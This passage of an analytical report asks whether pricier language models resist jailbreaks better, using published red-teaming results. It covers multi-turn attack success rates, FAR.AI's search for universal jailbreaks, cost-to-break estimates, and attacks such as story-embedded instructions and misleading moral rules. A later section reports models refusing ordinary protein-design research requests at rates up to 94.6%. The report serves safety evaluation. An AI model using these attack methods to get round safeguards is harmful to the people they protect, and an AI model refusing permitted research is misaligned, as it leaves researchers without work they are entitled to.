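In the single-turn results, the attack success rate (ASR) seems to fall much more steadily as price rises. It was about 65% for Nova Micro and 64% for Nova Lite, the two cheapest models. It was 34% for Nova 2 Lite and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, 18% for Gemini 3 Pro, 5% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for GPT-5.4. All five Claude models were between 2% and 4%.

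Conley and Chang give individual rates for nine of the 15 models and a range for the remaining Claude models. They also list every model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 Nano are not on the list, so their single-turn rates must have been below 28%. Every ordering that fits these figures gives a correlation between price and single-turn robustness of between 0.61 and 0.97, and even the lowest value is significant at the 5% level. Without the Claude models the correlation is at least 0.71, so Anthropic's models alone cannot account for the relationship.

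One possible reason is that expensive models are usually more capable, and capable models may be better at recognising a familiar attack. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that general capability correlates strongly with scores on fixed sets of adversarial prompts, but much less with scores under attacks that adapt to the model. If that holds here, the single-turn test partly measured capability, which usually rises with price, while the multi-turn test measured something that did not reliably improve with price.

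The models' order changed a great deal between the two tests. ASR was 55 points higher in the multi-turn test for Gemini 3 Pro and 54 points higher for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. GPT-5.4's ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, about twice the multi-turn rate of GPT-5.4 mini, which costs less than a third as much. ASR fell by 26 to 35 points for Amazon's models.

Amazon's results are odd because additional turns should never make a model harder to break, since an attacker in a conversation can always open with the best single-turn prompt. The results probably arose because the two tests used different material. The single-turn prompts that worked best asked for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, among other things, while the multi-turn categories with high success rates included murder and the extraction of hidden instructions. The number of turns alone therefore cannot explain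 the change in order.

A real attacker could use whichever method works better on a given model. A rough measure of this is the higher of the two rates for each model. Its correlation with price is between 0.57 and 0.81, which is significant at the 5% level, unlike the multi-turn result. Without the Claude models, the correlation falls to between 0.44 and 0.64, below the 0.65 needed for significance with ten models. An analyst who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either a significant link or none.

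Conley and Chang argue that multi-turn results deserve more weight because real attackers rephrase their requests and keep trying. Cisco's single-turn results, like Agarwal's fixed prompts, are still relevant to casual misuse, and the cheapest closed models did clearly worse on them.

### One model, one price, two results

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-turn ASR from 34.15% to 23.98%. The developer, release, attacks and list price per token were the same in both cases, so list price cannot explain the multi-turn gap of almost 45 points, which is more than half the range of the whole table.

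Customers probably paid more per query for the more robust setting, because reasoning adds output tokens. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore also remove some of the model's protection against jailbreaks. A comparison based on list prices would miss this effect.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. FAR.AI's testers, in the study described below, say that higher reasoning levels generally make a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chances to notice the attack and a monitor has more text to inspect. *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which compares models from several leading developers, found that models with better reasoning are not necessarily more secure. These findings are compatible, since switching on reasoning may help a particular model even if reasoning models as a group are no more robust than others.

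Even with reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast was not robust compared with the other closed models. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did worse. *A Safety Report* also found that Grok 4.1 Fast did much worse than GPT-5.2 in safety tests that combined images and text.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard of flagship models

Cisco's sample includes many small, cheap models. FAR.AI instead compared the flagship models of four companies in a leaderboard launched in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the developers' own services, so the results reflect any filters the developers had added.

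The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. None adapted to a model's replies. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, the test was meant as a minimum that any deployed model should pass.

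The attacks carried 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests asked for technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half were openly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have been expensive, so the testers eliminated weak attacks in three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests in each domain and kept it for that domain if at least four succeeded.
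2. They tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests and again required half to succeed.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that reached the 75% threshold as universal jailbreaks.

Three automated graders, all based on GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant and whether it contained enough of the harmful content. People checked 600 of these judgements. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so the count of universal jailbreaks is more likely too low than too high.

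| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, while none were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is much too large for grading errors to explain. The attacks were not tailored to any one model, so the expert had no special advantage against Grok.

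Passing this test does not make a model secure. Gleave said a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though it might take weeks. The most likely way to do so is with attacks that learn from each refusal, which FAR.AI left out of the test because they cost too much to run at this scale.

All four models are closed, so their developers could all add filters, but what they blocked differed widely. When the testers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 could answer. Google's service blocked almost all of the biology requests but none of the cyber or explosives requests. The service for Grok 4.5 blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and none of the cyber requests.

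Biology was also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. (FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain, which does not match this result.) Both companies could evidently protect a model well in one domain while leaving others exposed. Price cannot explain this difference between domains, since a model costs the same whether the request concerns biology or explosives.

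OpenAI's service blocked only 6% to 11% of the plain explosives requests at the start, yet no attack in that domain was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own refusals or later filters must have stopped the rest.

Gleave said this was because developers had started with biology, where the boundary between harmful and legitimate questions is clearer, and because safeguards take about a year to develop. He also said that developers' priorities differed widely. When FAR.AI reported serious universal jailbreaks, some developers treated them as urgent, while others replied that fixing them was not on their roadmap. Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. These accounts support the idea that spending on safety matters, but FAR.AI did not measure what any company spent.

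### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro by dividing what it spent on testing each model with random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Most of the difference between the averages comes from the number of jailbreaks, which was 3.5 times as high for Grok, while spending was only 1.4 times as high for Gemini.

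An average of this kind is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and does not know in advance which attack will work. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

1. **The cost of one attempt.** This is the number of tokens used multiplied by the model's price per token.
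2. **The number of attempts per attack.** The attacker first tries an attack on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. If a share *s* of attacks pass the first check, the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts.
3. **The number of attacks tried.** This is the size of the pool divided by the number of attacks in it that would be expected to pass both checks.
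4. **A correction for near-duplicates.** Ten variations on one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten different ideas, so the estimate rises when the successful attacks resemble one another.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and 5% of attacks pass the first check. The attacker then makes an average of 12.75 attempts per attack, which cost about $1.28. If 20 attacks in a pool of 1,000 would pass both checks, the attacker has to try about 50 attacks, which costs about $64. A correction factor of 2 for near-duplicates doubles the total to about $128.

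With the actual data, this method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. The amounts depend heavily on the method. For cyber requests to Grok, the simple average was $24, while the second method gives $206. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay still more, between $719 and $954 for Grok. But Grok remained the cheapest to break under every setting the testers tried, followed by Gemini.

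No attack passed for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the third step would require dividing by zero. The testers instead used the standard statistical rule that if none of *N* random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*N*. They therefore calculated the cost as though three attacks in the pool would have succeeded, which gave a lower bound of about $14,200.

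This bound depends more on how much FAR.AI tested than on how robust the models are. It is the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A larger test that still found nothing would have produced a higher bound for the same safeguards. The true cost could be slightly above $14,200 or many times higher, so the figures cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. The bound also applies only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches the same way.

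### Comparing attack costs with list prices

The cost of finding a jailbreak depends partly on the list price, because an attacker pays for tokens. If a developer halved a model's token price and changed nothing else, FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of jailbreaking it would also halve, although the safeguards would be just as strong. List price and jailbreak cost would therefore be correlated even if price had no connection with robustness. The number of universal jailbreaks avoids this problem, so it is the better measure to compare with price.

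Willison's April price list predates Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it includes Gemini 3.1 Pro at $14 and GPT-5.5 at $35. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on GPT-5.5 two weeks before the final round and found no universal jailbreak. It also found none for Claude Opus 4.8, whose predecessor, Opus 4.7, cost $30. In these comparisons, the more expensive models were more robust.

A comparison of four flagship models cannot establish a link between price and jailbreak robustness. Even if the two models that FAR.AI broke were also the two cheapest, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. Each model also comes from a different company, so the comparison cannot separate differences in price from differences in safety practice.

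The results of the two tests are more consistent by company than by price. Cisco found xAI's and Google's models the easiest to jailbreak in conversation, and FAR.AI found the same of their newer flagships two months later. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did much better in both tests. Their cheap models also did much better in Cisco's test. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano cost about a tenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro and had about a sixth of its ASR.

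More recently, in November 2026, Gray Swan tested two OpenAI models, the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. It also tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

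The cheaper OpenAI model was slightly less robust in both domains, the reverse of what Cisco found for GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions. The two OpenAI models differed by less than one percentage point, while Gemini 4 Neon was about three to four points worse than either.

A larger sample of closed models would give a firmer answer. The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched in December could provide that sample, since the firm tests closed models through their developers' services and also tracks their prices. The most relevant part is its test of common adversarial techniques. The overall score is less suitable because it also rewards answering harmless requests.

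## A monthly leaderboard that reports prices

F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, already publishes jailbreak scores and cost figures side by side. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) ranks ten models a month by the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which runs from 0 to 100. A higher score means a more robust model. The tables go back to February 2025 and mix open-weight with closed models, so the same calculation can be repeated over many months with a single tester. (A separate ranking, the Agentic Resistance Score, covers attacks by teams of AI agents.)

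### The score and the "cost of security"

F5 Labs produces a CASI score by attacking each model with jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that the model processes. It adds more than 10,000 new attack prompts every month. Unlike an ASR, CASI accounts for how serious and how complex each attack is, according to F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*. A model that a simple request can break therefore scores lower than one that only a sophisticated attack can break. The score also reflects the model's "defensive breaking point", which is the easiest successful attack and the least computing power it needs.

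The article gives neither the weights nor the formula, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores, and a CASI of 90 does not mean that 10% of attacks succeeded. F5 also has a commercial interest in finding that models are insecure or unpredictable, because such findings help sell its products. The article ends with a recommendation for F5 AI Red Team, the company's paid testing product, and F5 Labs presents the leaderboards in a press release alongside tools for controlling AI systems. F5 has no obvious interest in whether cheap models do worse than expensive ones.

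The leaderboard's "cost of security" (CoS) is, in the article's words, "the current inference cost relative to the model's CASI", where inference means running the model. The published figures fit a simple formula:

CoS = (input price + output price) ÷ (CASI ÷ 100)

In August 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a CASI of 97.40 and a CoS of 6.16. Multiplying 6.16 by 0.974 gives $6.00, the sum of the $1 and $5 on Willison's price list. The same calculation gives $5.25 for GPT-5.4 mini and $1.45 for GPT-5.4 Nano, which also match the sums of their prices on the list. F5's definition is too vague to confirm the formula, but three matches to the cent leave little doubt about it.

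CoS is unsuitable for testing the link between price and robustness because it divides price by the CASI score, so a low score raises it. A $6 model with a CASI of 50 would have a CoS of 12, twice its price. Haiku 4.5's price did not change between May and July, but its CoS rose from 6.10 to 6.48 because its score fell. Multiplying CoS by the score recovers the list price.

### The correlation in August 2026

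The table shows the results of applying this method to the August leaderboard. F5 Labs publishes no correlations, so the ranks and everything calculated from them are original to this report. As before, rank 1 is the cheapest model in the price ranking and the least robust model in the robustness ranking.

| Model | Developer | CoS | CASI | Price ($) | Price rank | Robustness rank | Squared difference |
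|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 1.58 | 91.68 | 1.45 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 1.67 | 89.79 | 1.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Nvidia | 3.54 | 94.65 | 3.35 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 4.51 | 93.18 | 4.20 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 5.68 | 92.37 | 5.25 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 6.16 | 97.40 | 6.00 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
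| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 12.29 | 97.62 | 12.00 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 15.46 | 90.56 | 14.00 | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 31.69 | 94.68 | 30.00 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 61.22 | 98.01 | 60.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 64, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 64) / (10 × 99) = 0.61. More expensive models tended to be more robust, but the correlation is just below the 0.65 needed for significance at the 5% level.

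Most of this correlation comes from one company, Anthropic. Its four Claude models had the four highest scores and were four of the five most expensive models. Removing them and ranking the other six again gives squared differences that sum to 32 and lowers ρ to 0.09, which is practically no correlation. Price also made little difference to scores among the Claude models. Fable 5 cost ten times as much as Haiku 4.5 and scored 0.6 points higher, while Opus 5, at five times Haiku's price, scored almost three points lower.

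The August result is therefore what one would expect if Anthropic charged high prices and also trained its models well, with no general link between the two. But it does not rule out a general link, because a sample of six models is large enough to detect only a very strong one.

### The same calculation in other months

Repeating the calculation for the four previous months gives a positive correlation every time. Without Anthropic's models, its size varies widely.

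| Month in 2026 | ρ, all ten models | ρ, without Anthropic | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.83 | 0.93 | 7 |
| May | 0.67 | 0.29 | 7 |
| June | 0.49 | 0.36 | 7 |
| July | 0.66 | 0.64 | 7 |
| August | 0.61 | 0.09 | 6 |

With all ten models, the April, May and July correlations are significant at the 5% level. Without Anthropic's models, only April's is significant, because the threshold for ρ is about 0.79 with seven models and 0.89 with six. The five positive results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the monthly tables share many models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, which are in all five.

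With Anthropic's models excluded, the July and August correlations differ so much mainly because the list of models changed. Four of the remaining models appear in both months, and the correlation among them was 0.4 in July and 0.2 in August. July's table also included two very cheap models with low scores, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at $0.42 and GPT-5 Nano at $0.45. By August both were gone, and GPT-5.6 Terra had joined at $14 with the second-lowest score in the table. Without Terra, August's correlation excluding Anthropic would be 0.50 instead of 0.09.

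Errors in F5's prices can affect the correlation as much as a change of models. The CoS for GPT-5.5 implies a price of $10 in June and $35 in July. Willison's list already priced GPT-5.5 at $35 in April, so the June figure is almost certainly wrong, and the table above uses $35. With F5's figure, June's correlation would be 0.65 instead of 0.49, which would be statistically significant.

The price implied for Claude Sonnet 5 fell from $18 in July to $12 in August. The drop may be a real price cut, but if Sonnet 5 still cost $18, August's correlation would rise from 0.61 to 0.70 and become significant too. June's implied prices for all three Claude models were about 4% too high, which does not affect their order.

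Other mistakes are easier to spot. The February 2026 CASI table has the same ten models and scores as April's. The scores probably belong to April, because they fit F5's April commentary, which describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 rising by about a point since March, to around 98. The November 2025 commentary gives the price of Claude Haiku 4.5 as $0.74 per million tokens, but 0.74 is the model's risk-to-performance ratio, from another column. In the summer of 2025, the price implied for GPT-4o went from $12.50 to $20 to $75 in three successive months. Prices from the 2025 tables therefore need more caution than those from 2026.

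A newer ranking points the other way. In early December 2026, the homepage of F5 Labs (2026) showed the top five models without their CoS:

| Rank | Model | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.90 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 94.65 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.08 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.82 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.34 |

Amplifying (2026), a website that tracks model prices, lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 for input and $10 for output, or $12 in total. The August table lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $14 and Opus 5 at $30. Their predecessors' prices suggest that Haiku 5.5 is the cheapest of the five models and Fable 5.2 the most expensive. If so, ρ is −0.70, meaning the cheaper models tended to be more robust.

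This is weak evidence of a reversal. The five scores are within 1.6 points of each other, and random orderings of five models would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. The results do suggest that, near the top of the ranking, more expensive models are little or no more resistant to F5's attacks.

### Models missing from the tables

F5 Labs tests many more models than it lists on its leaderboard. Its July run covered 55, according to its *Adversarial Tales* (2026). The leaderboard also included weak models until March 2025, but in April F5 Labs limited it to the ten highest scores, saying the purpose was to highlight the leading models.

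This limit is a serious problem for any comparison with price, because a model appears in the table only if it scored well. If most cheap models failed F5's attacks and most expensive models resisted them, the top ten could still show no correlation between price and robustness, since the cheap models that failed would be missing. Expensive models with low scores are missing too, and including them would weaken the correlation.

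F5's commentary gives scores for some models outside the top ten, including both lower-priced and higher-priced ones. In March 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 37.56, although it ranked second in capability among the models F5 tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which launched at $14, scored 64.44 that month, when a model needed about 86 to make the top ten. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the lowest score in August, 45.20.

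F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) also gives August rankings for two cheap models whose prices are known. Out of 31 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 22nd for robustness and DeepSeek V4 Flash was 28th. V4 Pro cost about $1.31 at the time and V4 Flash had cost $0.42 in April, so both were cheaper than anything in the August top ten. Adding them changes the result considerably:

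| Models included in August | ρ, all | ρ, without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Top ten and both DeepSeek models | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Top ten, both DeepSeek models and Grok 4.5 at $8 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The last row assumes that Grok 4.5 cost $8, the price that F5's April table implies for the earlier Grok 4.20. Any price between $5.25 and $14 would give the same correlation without Anthropic. Outside Anthropic, adding two cheap, weak models creates a fairly strong correlation, and adding one mid-priced, weak model removes most of it. These three models are not a fair sample of the 21 below the top ten, because F5 Labs discussed them for the large gap between their capability and security scores.

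The March 2025 leaderboard offers a better check, because it lists 14 models with scores from 18.73 to 94.94. Most of its CoS figures are copied from February, so prices for the models that appear in both months have to come from February's table. The correlation between price and score is about 0.45 for all 14 models, below the 0.54 needed for significance. Without the three Claude models, it is about −0.04.

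Several large mismatches between price and score explain the lack of correlation. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 cost about $0.62 and scored 86.04, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $6.25 and scored 27.38. In the one table that includes many weak models, price predicted robustness only because Anthropic's models were included. All of these models are now old, and a sample of 11 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

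Cheap models can also differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026), written for heads of corporate security, warns that switching to a smaller or cheaper model may change security, even within the same family. The evidence comes from two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. According to F5's *The authority trap* (2026), the two-billion-parameter version scored 1.28 and the four-billion-parameter version scored 80. The larger model cost only about $0.18, judging by its CoS on F5's separate agent leaderboard. Rejecting all cheap models would therefore exclude some that resist F5's attacks well, but choosing by price alone could leave a company with almost no protection.

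Even the top-ten tables are incomplete. F5's commentary gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores of 98.43 in April 2026 and 98.15 in May, which would have placed it first and second respectively, but neither table includes it. Adding it at a price of $18 would barely change April's correlation. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS AI Leaderboards* describes an online repository that it says contains the data behind the rankings. A complete set of scores, matched with prices from the same month, would allow a much better test than any top ten.

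### Scores that change while prices stay the same

A model's score can change sharply from one month to the next. Qwen3.5-397B scored 92.37 in May, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August, while its implied price stayed at $4.20. The scores of some models below the top ten changed more between July and August. GLM-5.2 rose from 46.58 to 74.65, and xAI's Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 to 70.28.

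F5 notes that companies can change the hidden instructions, filters and other safety controls around a model without changing its name. This could explain the rise in Grok 4.3, which customers reach through a service. It is less convincing for Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.2, because their published weights do not change from month to month. A host could have added a filter, but changes in F5's attacks are a simpler explanation.

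The scores of other models support this. All seven models in both the May and June tables lost points in June, and all six in both the July and August tables gained points in August. Several developers probably didn't all weaken their models in June and strengthen them in August. A harder set of attacks in June and an easier one in August would produce the same pattern. F5 Labs saw a similar effect earlier, in August 2025, when average scores fell by 12.5% the first time AI agents generated all 10,000 attack prompts.

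CASI scores from different months are not directly comparable because the attacks change. A company that bought Qwen3.5-397B in May and checked the leaderboard in June might conclude that the model had become less safe, when the test may have become harder. The correlations above avoid this problem by pairing each month's scores with the same month's prices.

The order within a month is still unreliable, however. In August, 8.2 points separated first place from tenth, less than the 12 points Qwen3.5-397B had gained since July. A slightly different set of attacks could have rearranged much of the table.

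The choice of attacks could also favour cheap or expensive models. In July, F5 Labs added an attack that hides harmful instructions in a short story and prompts the model to analyse the plot. F5 Labs reports that in the original study this attack succeeded 35% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. Another attack, which gives the model a misleading moral rule to reason from, was more successful against larger models. F5 Labs reports success rates of 45% against the small Llama-3.1-8B and 89% against Claude Sonnet 4. A test that relied heavily on the moral-rule attack could make expensive models look weak, even if they did well against the story attack.

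## Open and closed access as an explanation

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, and testers often run them without filters, so access alone could produce a correlation between price and robustness.

Three of the ten models in F5's August table come from developers that usually publish their weights: MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Without them, the squared rank differences sum to 30, and the correlation between price and robustness falls from 0.61 to 0.46. (This and the other correlations below are original calculations.) Access may therefore account for part of the August result, but seven models are too few to say how much, and four of the seven are Anthropic's.

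### Why open-weight models are cheaper

*State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to cost more than open models such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen.

Competition is one likely reason. Any company with suitable hardware can sell an open-weight model without paying to train it, so a developer that charges far more than the running cost risks losing customers to other hosts. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so it doesn't face this competition over the same weights.

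However, hosts undercut each other less than this account suggests. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. Most list prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own price. Competition may still hold down the developer's price, because other hosts could undercut it if it rose, but the study did not test this.

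One exception was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, where choosing among hosts for about 1.5 million requests cut the cost by 37.8% compared with the official price. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. Their finding that prices barely differ runs against that interest, which makes it more credible.

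The prices of open and closed models also overlap. Amazon's closed Nova Micro is cheaper than any DeepSeek model on Willison's list, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost almost the same as GPT-5.4 mini in April. A tester could therefore compare open and closed models at similar prices.

### What filters add to a test result

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists two safeguards that operate outside a deployed model, monitoring its use and controlling who has access, neither of which comes with a downloaded model.

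CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 compared self-hosted Chinese models with filtered US ones. The results show what a company would get if it hosted GLM-5.2 itself or bought access to Claude. The filters may have stopped requests that the US models would have answered, so the results do not show which developer trained its models better to refuse.

A model that is better trained to refuse harmful requests can still do worse in a test if the model it is compared with has a filter. Suppose model X answers 20% of harmful requests and has no filter, while model Y answers 40% but has a filter that stops four fifths of those answers. A tester would record 20% for X and 8% for Y.

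CAISI could have separated the two effects. It tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their filters switched off to measure their full ability. Sending the same harmful requests to those unfiltered versions would have let it compare their trained refusals directly with GLM-5.2's. CAISI's published safeguard results cover only the versions with filters.

The difference in filters also appears outside government tests of language models. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found no working safety filter on any open model in its sample, while the leading commercial models had safety mechanisms. The benchmark separates requests that the service blocked from those that the model itself declined, which most published success rates do not do.

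Repeated tests of closed models give some idea of how much a filter can change a score. The nonprofit SecureBio runs *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Some are hazardous enough that a model should refuse them for general users, while others are harmless or borderline. None are jailbreaks. Across 52 models, the share of hazardous prompts refused varied by more than 90 percentage points.

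According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one. All the refusals in the first run were soft refusals by the model, while almost all in the second were blocks by Google's service. SecureBio concluded that Google had added a filter or made an existing one stricter. The refusal rate for the same model therefore rose by 28 percentage points, nearly a third of the range across all 52 models.

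Filters can also become weaker or more selective. Between early October and early November 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The share of benign prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a single week, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced both changes to the number of blocked requests. Outsiders cannot confirm that the weights stayed the same, but the change in the type of refusal makes filters the most likely explanation.

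A second study of biology questions suggests that filters explain much of Anthropic's high refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the risk of the biological target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The developer's country did not predict refusals.

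Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) fell into the same category, as though the same few standard responses were used every time. In a smaller check on five models, the researchers changed the general instructions before each prompt. Refusal rates for the two Anthropic models moved by no more than 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other three. Weidener and colleagues attribute this consistency to Anthropic's service rather than the models' weights. Their explanation is plausible, but very uniform refusal training could produce the same pattern. The prompts were also ordinary research requests without jailbreaks, so a model that refuses more of them is not necessarily safer.

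These results make it hard to classify access as a confounder. Filters take computing power and staff time, and the price of a closed model may help pay for them. If so, a higher price improves robustness partly by funding filters, and an analyst who adjusted for filters would remove part of the link between price and robustness. That adjustment is right for a developer asking whether an expensive model is better trained to refuse, but wrong for a customer who will use the model with its filters on.

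### Surveys that include both kinds of model

In the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, found that open and closed models had similar safety scores overall, with open models notably lower only in biology. It monitored models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. If open weights were the main cause of weakness, surveys of many models should show a clear gap between open and closed ones.

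Filters may explain the exception. In FAR.AI's test of closed models a year later, Google's and xAI's services blocked most biology requests but none of the cyber requests. If developers were already focusing their filters on biology in 2025, closed models would have had an advantage on biology requests and little or none on others. Concordia did not test this explanation, and its safety scores also cover behaviour such as dishonesty, which has little to do with jailbreaks.

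Concordia's separate jailbreak test used 31 techniques and a scale on which higher scores are safer. About 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every test. The most robust models were therefore closed, even though open and closed models were similar overall. This can happen because some closed models are weak, as Grok and Gemini were in the later tests by Cisco and FAR.AI.

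The comparison is now more than a year old, and the models have changed. In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. After Concordia launched a new version of its monitoring platform on 19 July, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Those indices reflect models' capabilities as well as their safety, so the rise does not necessarily mean that safeguards had weakened. Neither headline finding compares open and closed models.

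Tech Against Terrorism's pilot also found that access was not the main difference between safer and less safe models, since the closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest. Falcon3's largest version has only ten billion parameters, so it costs far less to run than a flagship model. Its ranking suggests that a model need not be closed or expensive to refuse dangerous requests.

The pilot is less useful for comparing open models with closed ones overall. Only four of its 27 models were closed, so one developer could determine the closed average. The sample also included two open-weight models whose safety training other people had removed. These complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, so including them in an average would make open models look weaker than they were on release. With roughly 90 responses per model, each model's compliance rate has a margin of error of up to ten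 percentage points.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives some support to Falcon's high ranking. It found that Falcon models intervened often on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them. However, a model that intervenes often may also refuse harmless requests, and the terrorism pilot did not include any to test this.

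However, a model that behaves well on plain requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. In the ToxiGen test, Meta's Llama models produced unsafe text less than 0.12% of the time. Other Llama models failed almost completely against jailbreaks, both in Cisco's early test and in the study of open-weight models described below.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a recent survey when they worked as autonomous agents. An agent can behave badly without anyone attacking it, so this result is weak evidence about jailbreak robustness. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests are more relevant. They cover 54 models, and the company labels its model reports by whether the weights are open. Adding prices to those results would let researchers calculate separate correlations between price and robustness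 for open and closed models, on a larger sample than any used so far.

### Open-weight models compared with each other

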